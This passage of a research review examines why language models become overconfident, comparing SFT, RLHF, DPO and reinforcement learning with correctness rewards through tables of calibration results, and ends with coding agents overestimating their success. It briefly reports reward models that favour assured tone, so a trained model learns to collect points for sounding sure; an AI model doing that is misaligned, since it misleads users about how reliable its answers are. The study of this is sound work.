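| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
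| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning raised expected calibration error about as much as removing all the reasoning did, and hardly changed accuracy. However, the edit also removed other content. In a published example about the Danish Order of the Elephant, it cut five paragraphs to four sentences and deleted every expression of doubt along with the alternatives.

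Removing only the phrases expressing doubt or confidence made the model more overconfident but better at separating right from wrong answers. On TriviaQA, it then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the answers it gave 95% were generally right. This indirectly supports the idea that the model Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA began to state 100% confidence because training had removed the doubts from its reasoning.

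In the third test, three chat models received three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning before each question, and their calibration improved on both datasets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching its reasoning counterpart's. Qwen2.5's fell from 0.135 to 0.091, only about halfway to R1-Distill's 0.042. In the published abstract, Yoon and colleagues credit this test with "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the improvement. That claim is too strong for the Qwen2.5 result, because about half of the gap remained and could come from training.

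Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without long reasoning using the same parameters. When it stated its confidence as a class name without a probability range, reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. Accuracy on NonambigQA rose by less than a point, so nearly all of the improvement on that dataset came from lower stated confidence.

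### Separating distillation from reinforcement learning

Chat models are easy to beat on calibration. Developers usually train them on preference feedback, which may make them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, by contrast, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Yoon and colleagues didn't include base models, so their results can't show whether reasoning models are as well calibrated as base models.

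R1-Distill is also weak evidence about RLVR, because DeepSeek made it by SFT on 800,000 examples generated by an intermediate version of R1, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT gives much better calibration than RLVR. OR1-Preview is a better test, because Skywork made it by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning on maths. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) confirms that OR1-Preview was built from R1-Distill and tests the same two models on other datasets. The table shows how each measure changed from R1-Distill to OR1-Preview.

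| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon and colleagues, TriviaQA | 72.7% → 73.8% | 0.042 → 0.052 | 0.782 → 0.795 |
| Yoon and colleagues, NonambigQA | 49.1% → 47.0% | 0.195 → 0.219 | 0.749 → 0.759 |
| Yoon and colleagues, SuperGPQA non-maths | 40.1% → 42.8% | 0.245 → 0.186 | 0.537 → 0.593 |
| Yoon and colleagues, MMLU-Pro maths | 78.5% → 82.0% | 0.105 → 0.086 | 0.842 → 0.824 |
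| Zeng and colleagues, SimpleQA | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.611 → 0.615 |
| Zeng and colleagues, FreshQA | 36.3% → 36.2% | 0.483 → 0.442 | 0.769 → 0.789 |
| Zeng and colleagues, SuperGPQA | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.659 → 0.665 |

ECE fell in ten of the twelve comparisons that the two studies made. It rose slightly in the other two, on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, by about as much as R1-Distill's own ECE varied between resampled sets of questions. On FreshQA, which tests up-to-date facts, accuracy stayed the same while ECE fell, so OR1-Preview probably stated lower confidence than R1-Distill. This is evidence that reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't always make stated confidence less calibrated.

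Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepCoder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model trained further by reinforcement learning on code. This training lowered ECE on SimpleQA from 0.719 to 0.705, so it left overconfidence about facts almost unchanged.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a more controlled experiment. They first taught two models to write their reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. They then ran 500 steps of GRPO on maths questions, without the division by the standard deviation and without a reward for the confidence. The prompt format was the same before and after GRPO, which removes the main doubt about the HotpotQA experiment. Mean confidence can again be at most accuracy plus ECE.

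| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Ceiling on mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, maths | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 97% → 100% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 62.9% → 64.5% | 0.276 → 0.317 | 91% → 96% |
| 7B, GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 | 78% → 100% |
| 30B, maths | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 89% → 100% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.4% | 0.298 → 0.418 | 82% → 99% |
| 30B, GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 79% → 100% |

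In most earlier experiments, stated confidence began so close to 100% that it had little room to rise. The 30B model started lower, and its confidence rose so much that ECE got worse on every test, even though accuracy improved. On the maths questions, its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528. Both models reasoned before answering, so written reasoning doesn't prevent this effect.

OR1-Preview may have avoided this problem because it started with R1's tendency to question its own reasoning, and rewarding correct answers can preserve that tendency if it helps the model find them. OR1-Preview also differed from the *CALIBER* models in its training data, how long it was trained and how it stated confidence, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

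A model can also state its confidence more accurately yet be worse at declining to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill declined 76 and OR1-Preview 63. SFT on reasoning therefore caused nearly all of the drop. R1-Distill also had a higher ECE than the chat model on both datasets. That comparison favours the chat model, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, and the chat model had skipped many of those it was least likely to know.

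### When longer reasoning makes confidence worse

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found this when they forced reasoning models to continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of their reasoning.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. When the researchers varied the amount of reasoning, more of it increased overconfidence, especially on questions the models got wrong. The result for wrong answers needs careful interpretation because accuracy on them is zero by definition, so their expected calibration error is just the average stated confidence. The set of wrong answers also changes with the amount of reasoning, because a model that reasons for longer may correct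 some of its errors.

Longer reasoning can make a model more confident in a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without looking anything up. With more reasoning, the model attempted more questions and gave more false answers. It also reached its false answers earlier and repeated them more often.

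*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict experts' confidence in statements about climate science. As the model's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of their confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. A model could misjudge experts' confidence and still estimate accurately how likely its own answers were to be right.

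Other results, however, link longer reasoning to lower confidence. On tasks with several valid solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long reasoning became less confident as tasks got harder, while models with short reasoning stayed highly confident. Zeng and colleagues found that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. Easy questions may need less reasoning, which could explain part of that correlation, so it doesn't establish that reasoning longer about a given question lowers confidence.

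The content of the reasoning probably affects calibration more than its length does. Considering another answer gives a model a reason to lower its confidence, whereas repeating its first guess adds supporting text without new evidence.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Token probabilities also carry different information at different points in the reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du et al., 2026) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. The first is SFT on correct solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the second is GRPO with a binary correctness reward. The third is on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

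They measured confidence at each token from the k most probable next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }k}\log p(v)$$

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Li and colleagues used k = 20. The score can rank questions or solutions, but it can't show whether a model is overconfident because it isn't a probability of being right.

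Before the reasoning, they used this score at the first token to predict whether the model would solve the problem. During the reasoning, they stopped generating a solution if its score fell too low. After the reasoning, they took a vote among only the most confident 10% of 256 solutions.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy, all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy, all solutions → most confident 10% |
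| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| OPD | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

Confidence was most useful for stopping early in the SFT model and for choosing among finished solutions in the GRPO model. Choosing by confidence gained the GRPO model 5.4 points. More than half of that gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, though the results are averages of five runs.

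The GRPO model's AUROC of 0.320 is well below 0.5, which means its first token tended to be more certain on problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues interpret this as a poor sense of difficulty, but the first token's certainty still helps predict which problems the model will fail. On the 500-question maths test, reversing the ranking would turn the model's AUROC of 0.255 into 0.745, slightly better than OPD's 0.734. The first token of a solution is often a stock opening, so its probability may reflect the style of answer the model is about to write more than any judgment of difficulty.

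In the GRPO model, confidence was about the same for right and wrong solutions early in the text, then diverged once the model had committed to an approach. Ranking solutions by the model's confidence over only the last 40% of the text, and voting among the top 5%, raised average accuracy to 63.5%.

This conflicts with the finding by Wang, Lou and colleagues that GRPO made right and wrong solutions to the same question almost equally predictable. The two studies used different starting models and different measures of confidence. Li and colleagues also included a small entropy term in training, and Jin and colleagues found that such a term preserves more of the difference between right and wrong responses.

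## Preference feedback and outcome rewards as causes of overconfidence

Overconfidence in chat models predates RLVR. According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) both found that models trained with RLHF were overconfident, possibly because training had sharpened their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues (2023) then looked for prompts that would lead such models to state better-calibrated confidence.

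Preference feedback can raise a model's confidence by rewarding it for sounding sure, which a correctness reward can't do. It also concentrates probability, as RLVR does. The experiments that compare the two on the same models find both effects small or hard to separate, mostly because the models had already had other training.

### How a reward model learns to favour confidence

In RLHF, raters compare two responses to the same prompt x, and the reward model R learns to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. Its loss is

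$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 point means a 73% chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response. Nothing in the loss refers to whether a response is true. If chosen responses tend to sound more assured, the reward model can learn to give points for assurance, and the language model then learns to collect those points.

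Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, regardless of quality. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and appended a random rating to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low confidence.

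When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence rating, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models favoured the worse response much more often than they did without ratings. The bias varied in size between models and was weaker without the instruction to rate confidence.

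This bias can directly affect stated confidence only if the model states its confidence during training, and few chat prompts ask for that. Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B from an SFT checkpoint using PPO, with and without prompts that ask for confidence. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets on which the model answered without reasoning first. The ceiling is again accuracy plus ECE.

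| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Ceiling on mean stated confidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 94.1% | 0.55 |
| PPO, no prompts ask for confidence | 54.1% | 0.41 | 95.2% | 0.55 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| Same prompts, repaired reward model (PPO-M) | 54.4% | 0.37 | 91.9% | 0.56 |
| Same prompts, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 53.6% | 0.33 | 86.9% | 0.54 |

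For this model, ordinary PPO gave a lower ECE than SFT in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it worsens calibration. The harm appeared when a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating, which the reward model scored along with the answer, and the ceiling rose to almost 100%. With the same prompts but a different reward model, PPO-M lowered the ceiling to 92%, which is good evidence that the original reward model's bias caused the rise. The effect was smaller in Mistral-7B, where the ceiling was 94.7% after SFT, 95.8% after ordinary PPO and 96.5% after PPO with some prompts asking for confidence.

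PPO-M repairs the reward model by fine-tuning it on a preference dataset with a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of every response. The fine-tuning trains the reward model to favour the high-confidence copy of chosen responses and the low-confidence copy of rejected ones.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence rating from the response, gets a score r̂ for the rest, and adjusts that score using the stated confidence s (between 0 and 1) and a running average r̄ of earlier scores:

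$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 and states 90% confidence gets 1.9, while one that scores 0.5 and states 90% gets 0.1. If the weaker response had stated 20%, it would have received 0.8. Because the adjustment is linear in s, the model does best by stating 100% when it expects a response to score above average and 0% when it expects it to score below. The method therefore lowers confidence in weak responses but gives no incentive to state an accurate probability in between. Neither repair made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones (see the AUROC column).

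The same idea worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the four-copy comparison to the DPO loss and trained a Mistral-7B model further. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10, compared with 0.21 after ordinary DPO on the same extra data. On GSM8K with written reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72.

### Whether raters penalize hedging

A reward model could learn its bias from the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

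However, emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The data therefore suggest that raters mildly penalised doubt but did not reward certainty. Even the penalty for doubt may be partly deserved, because people and models hedge more when they know less, and raters may have rejected some hedged responses for being wrong or unhelpful. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases and did not compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

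They also gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with responses that contained only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula for reward models, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, a much stronger preference than the mild one in the datasets. The unusual test may explain part of this gap, since real responses don't stop before the answer.

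Reward models also penalised hedging in tests on complete answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Language models that act as judges have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama-3-70B judge favoured GPT-4o over GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o hedged. This bias can also affect RLVR when a language model grades the responses, as in Olmo 3's training on general chat.

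Dropping hedges makes an answer sound confident even if nothing replaces them. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the opening of an AI system's answer to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

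### How DPO widens the margin

DPO can learn the raters' dislike of hedging directly from the pairs of responses. It also has a mathematical route to overconfidence that doesn't depend on tone. Let the margin Δ be how much training has raised the log probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

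Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the model at the start of training. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where β is a constant, and its slope with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The slope is negative at every margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, though by less as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the slope is −0.05 at a margin of 0, −0.027 at 10 and −0.0007 at 50.

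Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Alignment Paradox* that DPO drives margins towards infinity, even on facts the model doesn't know. That holds if all raters of a pair make the same choice, or if each pair gets only one judgment. If raters disagree about a pair, the best margin is finite, because the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) equals the share of raters who chose the favoured response. DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule for the raters' choices, not for the truth of the answers. Xie and colleagues similarly distinguish fitting preference probabilities from fitting output probabilities.

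Even a finite margin can make a model extremely confident. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each, and 60% of raters choose the first. With β = 0.1, the optimal margin is ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the first answer by about 58. If training reached that optimum, the model would give the first answer about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters chose it.

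Real runs usually stop much earlier. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten passes over the preference data and tested it on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers with a length-corrected token probability of at least 95%. The model made 1,615 such errors before training, 1,630 after one pass, 2,409 after eight and 2,137 after ten. Between the first and the tenth pass, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. One ordinary pass therefore added almost no near-certain errors, at least in a model that was already overconfident.

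They also trained a version that stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for prompts where the starting model is uncertain. After ten passes, this version made 1,480 near-certain errors and kept its accuracy at 47.6%. Its ECE still rose from 0.28 to 0.36, so the ceiling removed many of the most extreme errors but did not stop the general rise in overconfidence.

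### What the two explanations predict

Preference feedback can reward a confident tone, while a correctness reward ignores tone but never rewards doubt. The two explanations therefore make different predictions for the three readings of confidence.

| Reading | Preference feedback | Binary correctness reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Rise for responses that raters favour, including false ones | Rise for answers that the checker accepts; errors gain probability only if the effect spreads from other questions |
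| Stated confidence | Rises for right and wrong answers alike if the reward model favours high numbers | Gets no systematic push, but may rise as a side effect |
| Behaviour | Hedging falls; the effect on refusals depends on what raters think of them | Refusals fall; hedging costs nothing if the checker reads only the answer |

A rise in stated confidence can't tell the explanations apart in practice, since Finlay and colleagues also found one under a correctness reward alone.

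Hedging is a better test of the preference explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared a base GPT-3 model with one trained with SFT and one trained with RLHF. The base and SFT models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. This fits the preference explanation, although the models may have differed in other ways.

Preference feedback might also make wrong answers look more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge answers from successive checkpoints of Tülu 3.1 8B, with and without the written justification. They looked at wrong GSM8K answers that a judge had accepted without seeing the justification. When shown the justification, the judges caught 72% of these errors from the SFT checkpoint but 60% from the DPO checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO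 makes all responses more fluent and so removes cues to errors. The evidence is limited because they sampled only 200 questions per benchmark, and few of the answers would have been wrong.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

In the largest comparison, Huang and colleagues gave five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models the same 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The last column is calculated from their counts.

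| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
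| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model assigned at least 95% probability, rose 10- to 35-fold after tuning. This was partly because the tuned models gave near-certain answers more often, but those answers also became less reliable. In the tuned models, 11% to 26% of them were wrong, compared with 3% to 4% in the base models, which is what good calibration requires.

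The difference in prompts explains much of the rise. The base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. Without the chat format, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 108 near-certain errors instead of 637. Its base model made 18, so the change removed about 85% of the increase. The same change removed about two thirds of the increase for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' parameters, but these figures support that only weakly. Even without the chat format, the tuned models' prompt didn't match the base models' prompt, because it lacked the two examples.

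The published counts are inconsistent too. The Llama-3.1-8B base model made 38 near-certain errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by dataset and 63 in the study of training stages. In the breakdown, tuning raised accuracy instead of lowering it. Near-certain errors rose by a large amount in every set of counts, but the exact size of the rise is doubtful.

Tuning also seems to weaken methods that detect errors by sampling. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.78 in the base models and 0.51 in the tuned ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to questions with near-certain errors, 68% of the errors kept recurring.

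The semantic-entropy test's drop to 0.51 may exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions. A related test of agreement between samples gave an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, but it included only answers with at least 95% probability. Such answers rarely vary between samples, whether right or wrong. If the semantic-entropy test had the same restriction, it shows little about the model's less certain answers.

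### The Tülu 3 checkpoints

The five pairs can't separate the effect of preference feedback from that of the other training stages, but the Tülu 3 project published a checkpoint after each stage. Huang and colleagues tested all of these checkpoints on the same questions.

| Checkpoint | Near-certain correct answers | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
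| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 6.5% | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

SFT added 195 near-certain errors, DPO added 363 and RLVR added 231. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend. The RLVR result is also evidence that training on checkable tasks can raise token-probability confidence on trivia.

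These increases don't measure what each method would do alone. RLVR started from a model that DPO had already sharpened, and it might have added more or fewer errors if it had started from the SFT model. The stages also differed in their data and length. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run DPO and RLVR separately from the same SFT checkpoint, and ideally also one after the other in both orders.

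SFT quadrupled wrong answers given with near-certainty. This is compatible with the argument that SFT favours calibration, because Tülu's SFT mixture wasn't a representative sample of trivia questions.

A second series of checkpoints, based on Mistral-7B, has SFT and DPO but no RLVR. Near-certain errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Confidence can therefore rise sharply without a correctness reward, but the counts are hard to interpret because answers grew from about 3 tokens to about 11 after SFT and 29 to 41 after DPO, and filler words such as "The official" affect the average token probability of a longer answer. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 95% to 80%, the SFT model made slightly more high-confidence errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

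### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues avoided the problem of order by training three separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one with SFT, one with GRPO and a binary reward, and one with DPO. Each copy was trained for 1,600 steps on the same data, which covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answer was correct.

Each cell below gives accuracy (%), ECE and AUROC. For GSM8K and the two versions of TriviaQA, confidence is the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer. For the other four tasks, it is the probability of the label the model chose. TriviaQA-RC supplies retrieved documents with each question.

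| Task | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 84.4 / 0.149 / 0.817 | 89.3 / 0.013 / 0.839 | 87.7 / 0.120 / 0.819 | 89.2 / 0.105 / 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 / 0.196 / 0.803 | 83.5 / 0.014 / 0.847 | 80.2 / 0.189 / 0.786 | 81.8 / 0.172 / 0.803 |
| AG News | 85.6 / 0.132 / 0.750 | 90.4 / 0.022 / 0.842 | 88.8 / 0.108 / 0.700 | 89.5 / 0.101 / 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 / 0.182 / 0.809 | 91.3 / 0.040 / 0.898 | 85.4 / 0.137 / 0.807 | 89.4 / 0.100 / 0.850 |
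| GSM8K | 92.5 / 0.069 / 0.773 | 94.6 / 0.030 / 0.897 | 94.2 / 0.052 / 0.799 | 93.8 / 0.047 / 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 / 0.255 / 0.829 | 52.5 / 0.050 / 0.908 | 54.4 / 0.191 / 0.869 | 53.3 / 0.172 / 0.851 |
| TriviaQA-RC | 72.7 / 0.158 / 0.863 | 72.3 / 0.066 / 0.924 | 73.4 / 0.150 / 0.886 | 72.0 / 0.123 / 0.850 |
| Average | 78.2 / 0.163 / 0.806 | 82.0 / 0.034 / 0.879 | 80.6 / 0.135 / 0.809 | 81.3 / 0.117 / 0.785 |

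GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE on all seven tasks compared with the starting model, although the abstract says they degraded the reliability of confidence. Average AUROC hardly changed under GRPO and fell by 0.02 under DPO, mainly because of GSM8K. Both methods did much worse than SFT, as Yaldiz and colleagues also found for GRPO.

Xie and colleagues also published the confidence and accuracy of ten equal-sized groups of answers for each task, which makes it possible to calculate mean confidence instead of a ceiling. These are the averages over the four tasks with fixed labels:

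| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 98.5% | 82.0% | 16.5 points |
| SFT | 88.2% | 88.7% | −0.5 points |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.8 points |
| DPO | 99.4% | 87.5% | 11.9 points |

GRPO and DPO raised confidence by the same amount, about 1 point. Overconfidence still fell, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. The starting model's confidence was already near 100% after its developers' GRPO training, so this experiment can't show how either method affects a calibrated model.

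The TriviaQA results show concentration of probability more clearly, because the binary reward applied to the model's "Yes" or "No" about its own answer. The model maximizes its average reward by always saying "Yes" when its answer is more likely right than wrong, and always saying "No" otherwise. After GRPO, confidence was 1% for a group of answers with 44% accuracy and 96% for the next group, with 67% accuracy. DPO produced a similar jump. In the starting model, confidence had jumped at much too low an accuracy, from 23% in a group with 24% accuracy to 98% in one with 34% accuracy. GRPO and DPO moved the jump close to 50% accuracy, where it should be for a yes-or-no decision, but confidence on either side remained extreme.

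The DPO result provides little evidence about human preferences because no rater compared the responses. The chosen responses were the SFT training labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or, for GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, empty strings. The experiment therefore tests DPO's loss on correctness data without testing the effect of raters' dislike of hedging. An empty string also gives the model no example of a plausible wrong answer, which may help explain the low AUROC on GSM8K.

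### Repairing confidence with SFT after reinforcement learning

The SFT result is also evidence that overconfidence after reinforcement learning is reversible. SFT on an RL-trained model cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised average accuracy by almost 4 points, but accuracy fell slightly on both versions of TriviaQA.

Xie and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K depended on the source of the training answers. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they sampled answers from the model itself and kept the correct ones, a method called self-distillation. This preserved the model's own style of reasoning, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When they used the dataset's original solutions instead, accuracy fell to 83.1%. To teach the model to judge its answers, they used a mix of correct and incorrect samples, each labeled with the right verdict. They trained and tested on the same seven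 tasks, so the repair might not work on unfamiliar ones.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look something up. Xie and colleagues had the model answer TriviaQA questions from memory and retrieve documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model's retrieval rate rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values fell in that range. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84% over the same thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model retrieved documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from always retrieving.

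## Overconfidence of agents about their own task success

Agents that write code or search the web usually overestimate their chance of success, often by 20 percentage points or more. It is less clear how much of this comes from reinforcement learning on outcomes. In the few experiments that compare a model before and after such training, confidence rose in agents that search and fell in agents that run code.

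### Coding agents judging their own patches

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A second copy of each model estimated the probability of success before the work, during it or after seeing the finished patch. This copy could read the code but not run tests.

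The table gives the average estimates. The last column gives the AUROC of the estimates made before the work, after the work, and after the work when the agent was told to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | After, told to find bugs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
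| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, each success rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, far less than the gaps between predicted and actual success. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing the patch than after, but this evidence is weaker because the 95% intervals overlap widely (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after).

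Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered every model's estimates of a patch's chance of working. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for working and failing patches, so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing patches, but neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for the Open Library website, which turned out to fail, an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

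Claude's average estimate of its chance of success also fell during the work, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. But the estimate fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so stopping work when confidence was low would have ended many attempts that were going to succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in earlier Claude models. They asked the working agent for an estimate after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Different prompts may explain the disagreement, because Kaddour and colleagues told a separate observer to consider signs of confusion.

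Barkan and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence affects decisions. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the contracts and earned more.

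### A terminal agent before and after outcome training

Most studies of agents' confidence compare released models without varying the training, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In one such study, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models.

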